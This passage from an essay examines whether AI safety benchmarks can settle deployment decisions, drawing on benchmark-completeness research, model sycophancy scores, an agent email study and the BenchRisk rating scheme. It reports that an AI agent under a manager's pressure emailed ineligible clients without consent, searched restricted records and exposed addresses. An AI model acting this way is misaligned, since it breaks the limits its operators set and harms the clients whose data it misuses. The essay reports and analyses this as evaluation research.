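Suppose a model's estimated risk is 0.7, the company rejects any model with a risk above 1, and R is 0.5. If g is 0.5, the true risk is between 0.45 and 0.95, so the company can deploy the model. If g is 1, the true risk is between 0.2 and 1.2, so the company can't tell whether it is above 1. In the simulation, the perfect benchmark settled the decision for every candidate when g was 0, for 69.9% of candidates when g was 0.5, and for 45.4% when g was 1. The researchers didn't try values of g above 1.

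These percentages show that the problem can be severe, but they aren't estimates of how often real benchmarks mislead buyers. The researchers chose the geometry, and other choices would have produced other figures. Adding R × g to the ranges raised their coverage of the deployment quantity to 94.91%. The researchers could make this correction because they knew g in their simulation, but nobody knows g for a coding score and unauthorized actions.

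A reliable fact can replace a measurement. In one simulation, adding a true constraint on the hidden quantity raised the share of candidates that could be settled from 16.1% to 97.0% without any wrong decisions. Safeguards can have the same effect for AI agents. If an agent has no way to send email, a company doesn't need to measure how often the agent would email the wrong people.

The paper's real data come from toxicology, materials science and pictures of handwritten digits, and include no language models. In the toxicology data, the evidence was seven laboratory tests of how a compound affects hormone receptors and similar proteins, and the decision depended on an eighth test, of a cell's response to stress. The rate of mixed groups was 97.9%, but someone who followed the majority in each group would have been wrong about only 1.19% of new compounds. A single exception makes a group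 mixed, so a benchmark can fail the formal test badly and still lead to few mistakes. The paper also has a version that accounts for how serious errors are, which would suit most buyers better.

Most compounds had the same result on the eighth test, so the error rate would have been low even without the other seven. Predicting from those seven tests produced about 15% fewer errors than assigning every compound the more common result.

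Mansouri and Arai report that their method cut errors from 1.19% to 0.027%. It settled 0.66% of compounds immediately and sent all the others for the eighth test, which supplies the answer. This is worthwhile only if the test costs less than about 1.2% of what a wrong decision costs. In one of their materials experiments, the best extra measurement settled 72.0% of cases, against 15.1% for the alternative. But that measurement was a second calculation of the property the decision depended on, with a correlation of 0.98, and the alternative was an artificial control. The result therefore mostly confirms that it helps to measure the property the decision depends on.

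### Ties between real language models

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides data for a small version of the test for language models. Gringras asked five models the same questions in several formats. The table shows how often their open-ended answers were safe on BBQ, the bias test described earlier, and on a test of sycophancy.

| Model | BBQ | Sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 75.0% |
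| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 60.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 99.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.5% | 29.3% |

Suppose the hospital from the first section has only the BBQ results, and its rule is to reject any model that scores below 55% on sycophancy. Opus and DeepSeek tie on BBQ, as do GPT-5.2 and Mistral, but the rule rejects only one model in each pair. BBQ therefore settles the decision only for Llama 4, one of the five models (20%). If the hospital lowers its limit to 50%, GPT-5.2 and Mistral both pass, and BBQ settles the decision for three models (60%). A benchmark's completeness thus depends heavily on the limit the buyer sets. With 140 sycophancy answers per model, the gap between GPT-5.2 and Mistral could also be due to chance.

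The case of Llama 4 shows a weakness in the test. BBQ settles the decision about Llama 4 only because no other model has the same score. If BBQ had enough questions to break every tie, each model would be alone in its group, and a bias benchmark would count as complete for a decision about sycophancy. Assigning each model a different random number would pass the test for the same reason. Mansouri and Arai guard against this by treating nearby results as equal and, in the toxicology experiment, by trusting a group only if it contained at least 50 earlier compounds. By their formula, 50 unanimous cases rule out an exception rate above 5.8%. A buyer is unlikely to find 50 language models with the same score, and four unanimous models would rule out only rates above 53%.

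The hospital's rule must also specify how to measure sycophancy. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 gave the safe answer 57.1% of the time and Opus only 42.1%, so a 55% minimum would exclude Opus, the best model in the table. Gringras warns that the gap between formats may come partly from the scoring, since a program matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while another AI judged the open-ended ones.

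### One model under two sets of instructions

So far the buyer has been choosing a model, but it will deploy that model with instructions, tools and data. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, studied how much the instructions matter at a small firm. He invented a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 employees and 415 contact records, and gave an AI agent the job of emailing quarterly results to clients. The agent was supposed to write only to current clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing. In the main experiment, 14 contacts qualified.

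One version of the agent's system prompt included these three conditions. The other described the agent only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting, which Voroshilov considers typical of small firms. A simulated manager then sent up to six messages complaining that too few people had received the email, but never told the agent to break a rule.

The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, emailed people it shouldn't have in 4 of 15 runs when the prompt stated the conditions and in 13 of 15 when it didn't. Chance would produce a gap that large in only about one experiment in 400. The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the first figure, but that comes from runs in which the manager sent only three messages. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people. The abstract gives 94% as the share of them who hadn't demonstrably consented, but that is the share who were ineligible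 for any reason. The paper's breakdown shows 131 without consent, or 60%.

Voroshilov also tested a set of controls that included a stated purpose, a limit on which records the agent could retrieve, and a check before each email. With all of them in place, none of 15 runs led to an improper email, even when the original prompt was vague. This is encouraging, but 15 clean runs rule out only failure rates above 18%.

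Voroshilov claims in the paper's subtitle that deployment practice, "not model capability", determines whether agents comply. The experiment shows that practice can matter a great deal, but it can't show that the choice of model matters less, because all the main runs used the same model. He also ran GPT-4o twice with the vague prompt, and it went wrong in the same way, but both runs hit a length limit. Comparing the effects of practice and model would require testing several models with both prompts. Voroshilov also scored the runs himself and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, though he has published his data and code.

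Although the study tested only one model, it shows why a table of model scores can't be complete for many deployment decisions. The model's benchmark results were the same with or without the controls, but it was much safer with them. A firm could reasonably deploy it with the controls and reject it without them, so the evidence has to cover the whole system. Similarly, *AgentS4D* (2026) reports from 6,560 runs of workplace agents that choosing the model with the lowest rate of unsafe behaviour didn't eliminate that behaviour, and that the rate still changed with the harness.

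In Gringras's main experiment, the software around the model changed some safety results a lot, but in opposite directions for different models. One set-up splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and then combines the answers. It lowered Opus 4.6's result on the sycophancy test by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Across all 60,112 answers from six models, the software explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The 0.5% figure would have badly misled a buyer of Opus 4.6 or Llama 4. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.879, and concluded that such a score shouldn't decide whether to deploy a model.

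### Whether a buyer can state the rule

Mansouri and Arai's test requires the buyer to have a clear rule. Voroshilov's firm had rules, but when it used the vague prompt, only its staff knew them. Writing them down made the agent behave better, and an evaluator would need them in writing to score the agent.

A written rule can still leave unclear what counts as a breach. When the manager applied sustained pressure, the agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs with the stated conditions, but emailed them in only four. A firm that counts only emails would find a breach rate of 27%, while one that also forbids the searches would find 100%. Even without pressure, in each run the agent reached one to five people whose eligibility was unclear because the firm's duplicate records contradicted each other. If the firm counted these cases as breaches, it would reject an agent that had done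 exactly what it was told.

Organizations may also want different rules for the same product. *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026), which tests agents that can see only some of the relevant documents, gives the example of a security team that prefers an agent to stop when information is missing. A team investigating a company before a purchase may prefer a partial answer with the gaps marked. A single score can't serve both teams, but each could write its own rule and check whether the benchmark's separate measures provide enough information to apply it.

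A rule is harder to write when nobody has thought of the fault. In some of Voroshilov's runs, the agent put up to 50 clients' addresses in a field that every recipient could see. Those runs would have passed a rule about who may receive an email. In April 2025 OpenAI's launch tests didn't track sycophancy, so even a benchmark that was complete for all the company's written launch criteria could have missed it. Completeness is always relative to a rule, so a buyer whose rule omits an important property can get a perfect result that doesn't cover that property.

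A result may not transfer between firms even if they use the same rule. With the main set of records, Voroshilov's agent dropped the investor requirement, which raised the number of possible recipients from 14 to 94. It kept the consent requirement, although dropping that would have raised the number to 140. He then changed the consent records so that dropping the investor requirement gave only 19 recipients, while dropping the consent requirement still gave 140. With these records, the agent ignored the consent requirement in all 15 runs. A firm would therefore need to test the agent on records like its own.

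### Rating the benchmark itself

Mansouri and Arai take the benchmark's results at face value, whereas McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, ask how far users can trust benchmark results. They examined 26 benchmarks and collected 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 precautions. Their rating system, BenchRisk, gives a benchmark points for the precautions in place.

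Each possible failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1. Precautions reduce either or both, and a benchmark earns points equal to the reduction in severity × likelihood. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like may tune their models to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restricts such runs. McGregor and colleagues judge that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and AILuminate earns 0.56 points.

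BenchRisk adds up the points and converts them to a score from 0 to 100 in each of five areas: whether the benchmark covers what it claims to, and whether its results are correct, consistent, understandable to users, and reliable over time. The table gives the average and two of the five scores.

| Benchmark | Average | Coverage | Reliability over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 74 | 51 | 75 |
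| ARC-AGI (private version) | 61 | 44 | 52 |
| WinoGrande | 51 | 33 | 4 |
| BBQ | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| MMLU | 40 | 50 | 11 |
| TruthfulQA | 38 | 31 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 31 | 17 | 5 |

Most benchmarks do badly on reliability over time because their makers publish the questions, which lets other researchers check the work but also lets developers train models on them. McGregor and colleagues accept that keeping questions secret makes a benchmark less useful to science, and recommend doing so only for benchmarks meant to guide real decisions.

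BenchRisk's ratings depend on expert judgment. When five of the researchers rated BBQ separately, their agreement was moderate (0.53, where 1 is perfect). Some of the researchers also helped create AILuminate, which ranked first. The team started its list of failures from problems it had found in AILuminate's predecessor, and acknowledges that this probably favours the benchmarks it examined early. Future ratings will rely on benchmark makers' own statements about their precautions, without requiring proof. I therefore trust BenchRisk more as a checklist than as a ranking.

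A high rating also doesn't make a benchmark suitable for a particular decision. WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, has a higher average than BBQ, but it would be of little use to a buyer worried about bias. In the coding example, A and B would still tie if the coding benchmark had a perfect BenchRisk score. A test of unauthorized actions could separate them, but it could mislead the company if B's developer had trained it on the test's tasks. The company therefore needs a measurement that is relevant to its rule and that it has reason to trust. It may struggle to find one because benchmark evaluations focus almost entirely on accuracy, as Princeton University researchers told NIST in a comment on its draft guidance.
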